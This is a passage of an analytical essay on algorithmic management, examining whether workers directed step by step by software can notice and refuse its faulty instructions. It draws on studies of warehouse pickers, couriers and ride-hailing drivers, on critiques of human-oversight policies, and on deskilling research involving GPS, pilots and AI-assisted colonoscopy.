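The studies support the part of the model about evaluating more than the part about prompting. Crowston and Bolici found no study in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. But when an AI suggested billing codes for medical records, experienced coders gained the most, because they were quicker to judge which suggestions were wrong. The one case of upskilling was a credit-card sales team. An AI made the first calls and passed on the customers who seemed interested, and human agents did the selling without its help. The best agents were 2.8 times more likely to make a sale than the worst, apparently because they wrote better scripts and could answer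 questions that nobody had trained them for.

In all twelve studies, the AI assisted people or took over part of their job, but never directed the whole job step by step. Crowston and Bolici also limit the model to information tasks and exclude physical ones. Applying it to a warehouse or a mail round therefore goes beyond its evidence and stated scope, though the same three activities are easy enough to look for there.

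| Worker | Chooses the input | Evaluates the output | Edits the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coder with AI suggestions | No, the record supplies it | Yes, checks each code | Yes, rejects codes and may add others |
| Italian postman | No, the scanned mail supplies it | Yes, if he knows the streets | Yes, adds a stop or leaves the route |
| Italian picker | No, the customer's order supplies it | Barely, compares the item with its picture | No |

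The postman is in much the same position as the medical coder, so his job could still reward skill even though software plans the route. The picker can hardly use any of the three openings for expertise, so on this model the job should level almost completely. Crowston and Bolici also cite a Danish study by Holm and Lorenz, which found that when computers gave the orders, people worked faster, under more constraints and with less autonomy, especially in medium-skilled jobs. That fits the prediction, though losing autonomy doesn't necessarily mean losing skill.

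An employer could make upskilling possible again for directed workers by giving them something to edit. Crowston and Bolici suggest letting people adjust the input even when the system fills most of it in. For the packer, that might mean a button to correct the bottle's height in the database, which would also spare the next packer the same problem.

Even in the hopeful cases, newcomers may not learn much if AI leaves people only the unusual problems. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task without it. Software outages at a call centre offer some evidence on this question.

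### The skill that a check needs

For this view to succeed, the judgement that directed workers keep using must be the kind that detects faulty instructions, and skill at repairing instructions may not be. The tall bottle forces the packer to stop, because it won't stand up in the box. Suppose instead that the software tells the packer to put bleach in with an ammonia-based cleaner, and both bottles fit. If they leak and mix, they give off a toxic gas. A packer who is very good at improvising with boxes could follow that instruction without hesitating, because noticing the danger takes some knowledge of chemicals, which packing doesn't teach.

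A high overall rate of noticing can hide this weakness. Suppose that workers can't carry out 70 of every 100 faulty instructions as given, like the one for the tall bottle, and they notice all 70. They can carry out the other 30 without trouble, and they notice only three of those. They notice 73% of the faults overall, which is better than the 60% in the first section's invented example. But the 27 they miss are all instructions that can be carried out, and some of the 70 would have held up the job even if nobody had been paying attention.

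How often workers improvise is therefore weak evidence of whether they can check an AI. Better evidence would be whether workers hired after the software was introduced notice faults in instructions that they could have followed without trouble.

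## The view that workers lose the power to refuse, not the ability to notice

Knowing that bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas doesn't help if the packer seals the box anyway. Scholars of workplace control think directed workers often see that an instruction is wrong but follow it because they have too much to lose by refusing.

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, describe salespeople at a telecommunications company who had to follow software recommendations about which customers to target. The recommendations often conflicted with their own judgement, and they couldn't see the reasons for them. Because they lived on commission, they only pretended to comply. The employer eventually fired many of them. The salespeople had clearly kept using their own judgement, though the case doesn't prove that they were right about the customers.

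The argument amounts to a comparison of costs. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability p that an instruction is faulty. Carrying out a faulty instruction would cost the worker L, in guilt, blame or danger. Refusing costs c in lost time or pay, and brings a probability d of losing a job worth J. The worker refuses if

p × L > c + d × J

The right-hand side is the cost of an override. In an invented example, L is $50, c is $5, d is 1% and J is $10,000. An override then costs $105, so the worker obeys even when certain that the instruction is wrong. If d falls to 0.1%, the cost drops to $15, and the worker refuses whenever p is above 30%.

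### How software raises the price

Kellogg and colleagues reviewed research from several disciplines on how employers use software to control workers. They start from Richard Edwards's older idea that employers control workers by directing, evaluating and disciplining them, and they find two ways software does each. Many of their cases show what makes it riskier for a worker to override the software, although they don't discuss this themselves.

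Software directs people by restricting and recommending. Restricting means showing workers only some information and allowing only some actions. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, the interface replaces workers' and clients' names with strings of letters and numbers, and many workers never speak to a human manager. Someone who spots a fault there first has to find a person to tell, which raises c. Recommending leaves the choice open but makes one option much easier. Uber and Lyft queued a driver's next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause the queue, but it restarted once they logged back in and accepted a ride, so they had to keep opting out.

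Recording and rating are the two forms of evaluation. In one large warehouse, a scanner program recorded when workers were late or searched a bin that didn't hold the right item. It turned this data into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low. If the item was missing because the database was wrong, the picker presumably lost points for the system's mistake, and stopping to investigate would have lowered the score further. Ratings affect future jobs, and one freelancer called them "the front door to our shop". A freelancer who refuses a client's bad instruction may get a low rating, which the next client will see.

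Discipline works by replacing some workers and rewarding others. Some platforms automatically remove workers whose ratings or acceptance rates fall too low, which raises d. When Kellogg and colleagues wrote, many platforms had three times as many contractors as clients and could easily do without some of them, though workers with specialised skills were in a better position. Rewarding discourages refusal even if nobody punishes it, because workers who accept their assignments get more work, higher pay and more flexible hours.

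Employers can also use similar software with less harm to workers. The platform LeadGenius let workers contact junior managers with questions during their shifts, and paid those managers for the time spent answering. At a digital marketing agency, managers softened the software's evaluations in how they dealt with staff, which reduced stress and encouraged learning.

### Work games

What workers would lose by refusing can't explain why some people follow a demanding system with enthusiasm. The sociologist Michael Burawoy encountered this enthusiasm in the 1970s, when he worked as a machine operator in a South Chicago factory. In Social Science Bites' *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016), he recalled that industrial sociologists had always asked why workers were so lazy, but he wanted to know why his coworkers worked so hard. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he argued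 that they worked hard because they treated the work as a game.

The factory paid by the piece, and operators who produced more than 100% of the set rate earned extra. They called hitting their target "making out". Some were satisfied with 125%, while others were in a foul mood below 140%, the ceiling that everybody recognised (Minotakis, 2026, *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*). Foremen helped them reach their targets. According to Cosmonaut's *Putting Labor Process in Play* (2025), operators had to understand the "angles" of a job, or how success or failure at one stage would affect the next. Burawoy took three or four months to learn this, and his colleagues hardly noticed him until he did.

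Burawoy concluded that people who play a game accept its rules by playing. The operators argued over who got the easier machines, but they took the piece rates and the factory's organisation for granted. They were furious when he asked why they were working so hard, because they didn't believe they were working hard.

The operators were still sharp and observant, since making out took a lot of ingenuity. But the game gave them no reason to look for problems that didn't hurt their rate. They also had more protection than most directed workers today, because the factory could not easily fire them and guaranteed a minimum wage however little they produced. They went along with the system anyway, which counts against the view that workers obey only because they fear the consequences of refusing.

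Minotakis thinks games under algorithmic management produce shakier consent. Burawoy's operators knew the rates, but a delivery rider has to guess how the app hands out orders, and the pay can change suddenly. Riders still compete to work out the system, but they are quicker to turn against it in a dispute.

### Tricks at Amazon

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) applies Burawoy's idea to Amazon's American warehouses. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 sites in 12 states. Amazon measures these workers by how many items they handle per hour. Community members said the standard for new pickers was over 200 an hour, rising to 420 in peak season.

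The interviewees noticed plenty of faults. Scanners logged them out in the middle of a task. When a conveyor broke down, the system counted the delay against them. One interviewee said that pickers who followed the computer's instructions kept making the same trips back and forth.

The workers rarely refused openly. Instead, they used what they called tricks. A picker whose route was too spread out would log out, wait five minutes for the system to give the route to somebody else, then log in again and hope for a better one. Another printed the barcodes of shelves and items and scanned them all while standing in one place. A worker with ten copies of a book to put away scanned one copy ten times and then shelved the whole pile.

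These overrides don't amount to a human check, because the bad route goes to a colleague, the records look as if everything went to plan, and nobody who could fix the software hears about the problem. Cheon and Erickson regard most of the tricks as both resistance and consent, because workers deceive the system to reach the targets Amazon set. They found little sign of workers acting together. People at isolated workstations rarely exchanged tips in person and instead learned from one another online.

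To contest the system's records openly, a worker has to persuade a manager. If the system records a few minutes of inactivity, the worker has to explain them, and the manager may accept the explanation or give a warning. One interviewee said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant dismissal. Others thought it important to stay on good terms with managers so that the managers would correct the record.

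### Constant small choices

Ride-hailing drivers may have no manager to persuade. Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton that she drove part-time for three years without ever speaking to an Uber employee. *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (Cameron, 2024), which draws on a seven-year qualitative study of the industry, found that many drivers liked the work and felt they had choices.

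The choices are small but frequent. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver might complete a dozen rides in a shift and interact with the software more than a hundred times. Some drivers follow the app's suggestions closely. Others try to work around it, for instance by switching the app on and off or by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Cameron found that both approaches made drivers feel skilful and led them to work enthusiastically in ways that served the company.

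This makes the number of overrides a poor measure of how well people check an AI. A driver who declines ten rides to raise the fare has overridden the software ten times without catching any faults.

### When nobody knows what a refusal will cost

In *Freedom under algorithms*, Donoghue (2025) argues that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee the results of their choices. For example, a diner might always order the healthiest dish on the menu, but the kitchen sends out a random dish every time. She can order whatever she likes, but her choice has no effect on her health.

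Donoghue thinks management by software puts workers in a similar position, for two reasons. Systems that learn from data are hard to predict, even for their developers, and they keep changing. Workers also lose the ordinary social contact through which people learn how a human boss thinks.

Uber drivers have a contractual right to refuse a ride, and the company's policy is not to penalise them for cancelling one over safety. But research that Donoghue cites found that drivers accept passengers they believe to be dangerous, because they fear that Uber will deactivate their accounts. On paper, d is zero. A driver who has heard of colleagues losing their accounts for no apparent reason won't treat it as zero, and even a small risk is expensive when the job pays the rent. In a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, 81% said that driving for the apps was their main source of income, and two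 in three had lost access to an account at least temporarily. (A drivers' group helped run the survey, so drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.)

Donoghue doubts that explaining decisions afterwards would solve the problem. The driver needs to know the consequence before refusing, and the system may treat a similar refusal differently next time.

Drivers would refuse even less if they knew that every refusal led to deactivation, but unpredictable punishment makes a promise of protection hard to believe. Human managers can have the same effect. Cheon and Erickson found that the managers were the unpredictable part at Amazon, because workers couldn't be sure whose explanation managers would accept. An appeal to a human may therefore do little to encourage refusal unless workers can roughly predict how that person will decide.

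### Training or protection

If this view is right, protecting workers who refuse will do much more to restore the check than training them to spot faults. If the workers in the first section's example still noticed 60% of faulty instructions but refused only 10% of those, instead of half, they would stop 3% of the faults. Training that raised noticing to 90% would increase this to only 4.5%, while protection that raised refusal to 90% would increase it to 27%.

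The field studies can't show that workers notice faults at anywhere near that rate. Workers can only tell an interviewer about the faults they noticed, so interviews tend to make them look observant. Cheon's interviewees also came from forums where people discuss how the system works, and most of the faults they described affected their own scores or workload. They might be much slower to spot an instruction that harms only a customer.

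The drivers who pick up passengers they are afraid of are better evidence. They notice a danger that threatens them personally and still don't refuse. What happened to nurses, delivery drivers and Amazon managers who did object is more direct evidence of the consequences of objecting. Legal protection for overrides could make those consequences less severe.

But workers who obey for years may also lose the habit of judging. Checking an instruction takes effort, which is wasted if the worker will obey regardless, as in the earlier example where an override cost $105. Even if an override cost only $15 and one instruction in a thousand were faulty, checking would gain the worker an average of 3.5 cents per instruction (($50 − $15) / 1,000), so a tired picker with a rate to meet might reasonably skip it.

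There is only a little evidence for this. In the drone experiment *Don't blame me*, people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, but a single experiment can't show what years of obedience do. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who sometimes helped to run the picking, admitted that she had started to treat her colleagues as numbers. On busy days she would send somebody to pick for ten hours and forget to say hello. She was chasing targets rather than following a device step by step. Although she later saw that something was wrong, she hadn't noticed it at the time.

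If obedience does dull judgement, protecting workers who refuse will achieve less the later it starts. Suppose the share of faults that workers notice has fallen from 60% to 30% by the time the employer introduces this protection. Raising refusal to 90% then stops 13.5% of the faults instead of 27%. An employer that introduced the protection after years of directed work could find out which account is right. Refusals of faulty instructions would rise almost at once if workers had been noticing the faults all along. If they had stopped looking, refusals would rise slowly, and perhaps mostly among people who learned the job before the software arrived.

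## The view that checks on AI should not rest on the workers it directs

Protecting workers who refuse instructions also protects those who refuse sound instructions. The formula in the first section left out the harm from those refusals. Employers think this harm is large, as do many operations researchers, who study how to run warehouses, delivery fleets and similar operations efficiently. Other critics doubt that people can oversee AI at all under ordinary working conditions. All of them would prefer safeguards that work even if workers don't know what they are handling.

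### Overrides that make things worse

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, examined 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai, where couriers often left the routes that software recommended. Couriers tended to head for the nearest stop, especially when the route was complicated or traffic was heavy. This can add a lot of driving. For example, a courier on a straight road might have one parcel to deliver 1 km to the east, another 3.5 km to the east and a third 1.2 km to the west. Always going to the nearest remaining address means driving east, then west, then east again, for a total of 7.9 km. Starting with the western parcel reduces the total to 5.9 km, even though the first leg is longer.

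The deviations in Shanghai made routes and travel times longer than the predicted optimum, especially among inexperienced drivers. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the couriers, because a plan that ignores a locked gate looks faster than any route a person could drive. Still, the couriers' preference for the nearest stop suggests that many deviations came from a rule of thumb rather than anything they had seen on the street. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that deviations also slowed packers at Alibaba, though some of those packers had information the algorithm lacked.

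Employers also worry that workers will use discretion for their own benefit. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), a study of delivery agents who handled 3.4 million parcels, argues that agents can get away with false remarks about a delivery because nobody sees what they do. If a company can't tell whether a "road closed" remark is true, it has a reason to distrust all such remarks.

The best experiments on overrides involve people whom software advises rather than directs. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes one that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran with an American car-parts retailer. Software flagged underperforming products for removal, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at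 random. The stores where it followed them were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for software to learn from, while buyers can ask their contacts at the suppliers how a part is selling. Most of the products were older, so the buyers did worse overall.

Judges who decide on bail also tend to do badly when they override an algorithm. In the working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An employer might conclude that only a few people should have the power to override, provided there is some way to identify them.

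Some workers may even prefer to have software in charge. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes an experiment with 50 pickers at an Alibaba warehouse. Half got their lists of items from a manager, and half got them by scanning a barcode. An algorithm had set all the lists, but the pickers who believed an algorithm had set theirs rated the process as fairer and worked at least 15.6% faster. This suggests that people suspect favouritism when a manager hands out the work. The experiment doesn't show how they would react to a faulty list.

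All these studies measure everyday results such as profit, speed or accuracy, but a check on AI may be most valuable for rare, serious faults. If couriers make 10,000 deviations that waste $1 each, and one of them also saves a $40,000 van from a flooded underpass, the deviations save $30,000 overall. A study done in a dry month would record only the waste. An employer could reply that feeding flood warnings into the routing software would be cheaper than paying for thousands of needless detours. That is a good answer for dangers somebody has foreseen, such as floods, but not for unforeseen ones.

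### Measuring software that people override

Some employers want to enforce the software's decisions so that they can find out how good those decisions are. Amazon has been testing software that recommends where warehouse employees should work, and some managers have kept overriding it. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relayed a Business Insider report, says that, according to an internal document, nobody can really measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that constant overrides also seemed to make it harder for Amazon to improve the system. Amazon disputed the premise of the Business Insider report and said that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

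When managers override many of a software system's recommendations, the company may not be able to tell whether the software is any good. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations. Managers follow 600 of them, and 540 of those turn out well. Nobody knows what would have happened if managers had followed the other 400. The software could have been right anywhere from 54% of the time, if all 400 would have failed, to 94%, if all 400 would have worked.

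The company could measure the software's accuracy by enforcing every recommendation, but it would learn nearly as much by enforcing a random sample. It could block 40 of the 400 overrides at random, much as the car-parts retailer ignored its buyers in random stores. If the software's choice worked in 20 of those 40 cases, it would probably have worked in about 200 of the 400, for an overall accuracy of around 74%, give or take six percentage points. Amazon's documents were therefore right that the company needed some enforcement, but it could have learned a lot while leaving managers most of their discretion.

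Even a random sample requires somebody to carry out instructions that a person on the spot thinks are wrong. That is tolerable if the worst result is a short-staffed packing line, but no hospital could ethically make a random sample of nurses give doses they believe are lethal. For the most dangerous instructions, an organisation has to measure accuracy another way, such as by running the software on past or simulated cases.

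### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human oversight because he thinks it protects institutions more than it protects the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two main flaws. First, people can't do the oversight that the policies assign to them. Second, because the policies require a check that people can't provide, agencies can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and everyone feels safer than they should. If an algorithm then harms somebody, the front-line operator takes the blame instead of the agency and the company that sold the software.

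One reason oversight fails is a lack of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) discusses Google's spam protection for Gmail, where human overseers review many cases on a tight schedule. They may also be bad at judging whether Google should ban an account.

The second flaw implies that a weak check can be worse than none. Suppose thorough testing would catch 80% of a system's faults before launch, but officials cut back on testing because they expect caseworkers to catch the rest, and it catches only 60%. If the caseworkers stop 15% of the remaining faults, the two safeguards together stop 66% (60% plus 15% of 40%). Thorough testing would have stopped 80% without caseworkers and 83% with them. Green's case against these policies is therefore strongest if a promise of oversight does make institutions less careful. That is plausible, but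 it is harder to prove than the failure of the oversight itself.

Green proposes a two-stage process that would shift the burden of justification onto the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. Critics now often have to show, after a system is already in use, that its overseers are failing. Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted caseworkers to review 60 decisions a day might have to plant errors in a trial and show that caseworkers could find them at that pace.

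Green writes about government, where the people who oversee an algorithm usually have some formal authority to disagree with it. Pickers and delivery riders have less authority and often less time, so his doubts about oversight apply more strongly to them. His remedy is harder to apply to private employers, which have no voters, so someone else, such as a regulator, would have to give the approval. One trial before launch also wouldn't be enough, because it would test staff who had learned the job before the software arrived.

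### Safeguards that don't depend on the worker

If front-line workers can't provide the check, an organisation can spread it across other people and machines. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Only the first, real-time oversight, needs someone to catch a fault in the moment. It means correcting single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight means looking at many outputs together. For example, a designer might notice that a model's performance is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

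The earlier example of a packer whose software put bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner in the same box shows how such safeguards could work. Before launch, engineers could run a million old orders through the software and count the dangerous combinations. They could also program a limit that prevents the software from ever putting those two products together. An inspector who knows chemistry could open a sample of boxes each day. The company could collect reports of leaks and use an automated monitor to look for patterns in them.

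The limit is probably the best of these safeguards, because it works even if the packer knows no chemistry and is too afraid of the manager to refuse. But it depends on an engineer thinking of the danger beforehand and on the database listing the ingredients correctly. The database in the other packing example had the wrong height for a bottle, and it could just as easily have the wrong ingredients for a cleaner.

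Online fashion retail offers some evidence of what is lost when human judgement is removed from such a system, though the stakes are commercial and the people involved are managers, not directed workers. At the European retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts by default. Built-in limits restrict weekly price changes and the size of discounts. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market closely, can override the algorithm's prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

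The first of two experiments covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and considered only overrides that a formula predicted would do badly. Zalando blocked some of these, and profits rose. One weakness of the managers' prices was that managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it. In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, Zalando blocked all overrides in the treatment group. Revenue fell, and there was no significant effect on profits. Overrides that the formula rated highly had increased profits.

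Zalando therefore gained by screening out bad overrides but lost revenue when it blocked them all. The experiments took place while the company still employed people who knew the market, so the results can't show what would happen after years without managers' pricing decisions. Copying the screening method for safety would be risky. A formula can learn which prices tend to sell boots from a great many past sales, but the most important safety objection may have no precedent.

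### What specialists and monitors miss

Specialists usually learned what they know by doing the work. Amazon drew on that kind of knowledge to build its earlier staffing software, AutoFlow. According to BloombergQuint, managers used to decide how many people each station needed with spreadsheets and intuition. From about 2014, Amazon flew the people who made the spreadsheets to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program. At first the program recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another, which anyone who had run a shift would have known was impossible. Once software has done the planning for long enough, nobody will be left who learned planning by doing it. Unless the employer pays to keep its inspectors in practice, they will lose their skill as Bainbridge's operators did.

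Workers also have local knowledge that the software lacks. A Chinese food courier in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) complained that the app treated a railway line as easy to cross, when crossing it required a large detour. Drivers consider congestion, parking and fuel stations too, and *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) calls writing all this knowledge down "an insurmountable task".

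Amazon has tried to capture some of this knowledge without writing it down, through a research challenge in which entrants used machine learning to predict the routes that experienced drivers would choose. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) points out that such a route can take longer than the planned one and still be justified because it is safer or easier to drive. The challenge was possible only because drivers had departed from their planned routes. A company that enforces every route can measure how well its plan works, but it stops learning what drivers would have done instead.

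People who watch from a distance can also mistake a good override for misconduct. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) found that customers who follow a food courier on a map readily interpret a detour as opportunism. One participant admitted that some couriers take winding routes because they have accepted too many orders, but said that most odd routes come from unexpected problems on the job. An inspector looking at the same map could easily make the same mistake as the customers.

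Automated monitors also have blind spots. For example, one that looks for patterns in reports of leaking boxes can't detect a leak that nobody reported.

If tests and monitors tend to miss local problems, directed workers may be more useful than their overall record suggests. In the example about Green's argument, caseworkers stopped 15% of the faults that testing had missed. If the missed faults mostly involved local conditions such as railway lines and closed bridges, workers on site might stop half of them. The weaker testing and the workers together would then stop 80% of all faults, as many as thorough testing would stop alone.

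Incident reporting also depends on workers. A packer with no power to refuse an instruction can still report that two bottles leaked and gave off a strange smell, but only after noticing this and realising that it matters. A company that leaves every decision about stopping work to specialists therefore still needs workers who can recognise problems.

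## Does following instructions erode skill?

The most direct test of whether following instructions erodes workers' skill would be to switch off the instructions and see what the workers can do without them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for pickers, couriers or other workers whose software directs each step of their job.

The closest substitute for studies of pickers is research on drivers who follow a navigation device. Pilots and accountants whose software took over part of their work are less like pickers. Doctors, programmers and call-centre agents who get advice from AI are less similar still, because they can ignore the advice, but the strongest studies are mostly about this last group.

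### Drivers who follow directions

A driver using turn-by-turn navigation is in much the same position as a picker. The device chooses each turn, and the driver follows it without needing to know where it leads. The main difference is that a private driver can take another road without being punished.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, assessed the lifetime GPS use of 50 regular drivers, then had them navigate virtual environments without it. Drivers with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory. This correlation can't show that GPS use harmed their memory, because people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. Following the same people over time is better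 evidence, but 13 is a very small sample, and drivers whose memory was already getting worse might have turned to GPS for that reason.

*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports less worrying results. Healthy older adults who depended more on GPS rated their own sense of direction lower, but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. This may be because they built up their ability before GPS was common. If so, a skill built over decades can survive a lot of disuse. The paper also cites experiments in which younger people learned a route less well when they drove it with GPS. A postman who follows the software's itinerary might therefore keep his general ability to find his way, but fail to learn the streets of a new district.

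Hours of GPS use are a crude measure. A driver who studies the map first and listens only at difficult junctions may report the same hours as one who follows every instruction. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that very little research has examined how people use these devices.

Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking GPS navigation* that turn-by-turn directions make people passive and leave them with a poor knowledge of their surroundings. They propose instead a kind of audio compass that uses sound to guide people towards the destination while they choose the streets themselves. Both devices are meant to get people to the same place, but only turn-by-turn directions take away the choice of route.

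London's licensed taxi drivers train for years to find their way around the city. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire (2010) had them learn the layout of an unfamiliar town. The drivers were better than other people at following routes through the town and at forming a map-like picture of it, but did less well when they had to fit a new district into the London they already knew. The study suggests that the skill carries over to new places, though people with unusually good memories may be more likely to become taxi drivers. It didn't include drivers who follow software. Comparing these taxi drivers with ride-hailing drivers who have followed an app for just as long would come much closer to testing the effect of directed work.

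### Pilots and accountants

Automation seems to affect some skills more than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2014 study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues. The pilots' manual skills were largely intact, but they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

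This pattern is a bad sign for directed work, because pickers no longer practise making decisions. Pilots also have more reason than pickers to keep thinking ahead, because they remain responsible for the aircraft and train for emergencies. But pilots spend long periods watching instruments, and some of their loss of skill may come from boredom rather than from having no decisions to make.

A 2023 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes an accounting firm whose software had long handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The staff came to rely on it and paid less attention to what it did. Neither they nor their managers realised how much knowledge the staff had lost until the firm stopped using the software. The study covers only one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand, so the size of the loss is unknown. Still, it is a rare case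 of an employer taking such software away, and it suggests that workers may be poor judges of whether they could manage without it.

### Doctors who look for polyps

The most famous evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor decides what to do about them, so this is AI-assisted work. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

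*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 expert endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average. At the end of 2021 the centres joined a randomised trial that switched an AI system on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, even though the centres were taking part in a randomised trial.

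The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by about a fifth (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). With AI, the rate was 25.3%. Anyone who compared only 22.4% with 25.3% would conclude that the AI raised detection by about three points, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, but an employer could still make the same mistake by comparing new software with the unaided work of people who already depend on it.

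Critics object that the patients examined before and after the AI arrived were different. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Men tend to have more adenomas and younger people fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, which hardly changed the result. But they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was missing for more than a third of patients.

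A more serious problem is that the study has no data on withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they pulled the camera out. Doctors who hurry see less. Their pace may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations that qualified for the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may have changed much less, since screening had stopped, but without withdrawal times nobody can tell whether they hurried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

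The study's other measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination. But they are so rare that the confidence interval extends to 0.03 in either direction, so the data are consistent with a fall of nearly half.

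The doctors are unlikely, however, to have forgotten in three months what they had practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses. They also cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills, so the aviation evidence is more mixed than the Casner study alone would suggest.

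If the doctors had merely stopped searching as hard, their detection rate should recover once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

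| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it. They also appeared to do better afterwards than they had at the start, but this improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients.

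The result is reassuring, with some gaps. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group had also gained about 17 months of practice since the first phase and might have been expected to improve, so a flat result could mean that practice offset a small loss of skill.

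Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the harm may be temporary. In directed work, however, the instructions normally never stop, so a picker would stay in the position of the Polish doctors for as long as the job lasted.

Timing can't explain the third study's result, though. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one centre that used AI in half of its endoscopy rooms throughout. The researchers analysed 4,712 examinations after matching similar patients. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had found the most adenomas before the AI arrived improved further. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but warns that developers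 of the AI system were among the researchers. The editorial is wrong that the Polish loss was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, since that study had only experts. Three years is also long enough for ordinary improvement to hide some deskilling.

### People who learn with AI

All of these endoscopists knew how to do a colonoscopy before they started using the AI. Researchers have to study learners to find out whether people acquire a skill at all when AI helps them, and several have run randomised experiments.

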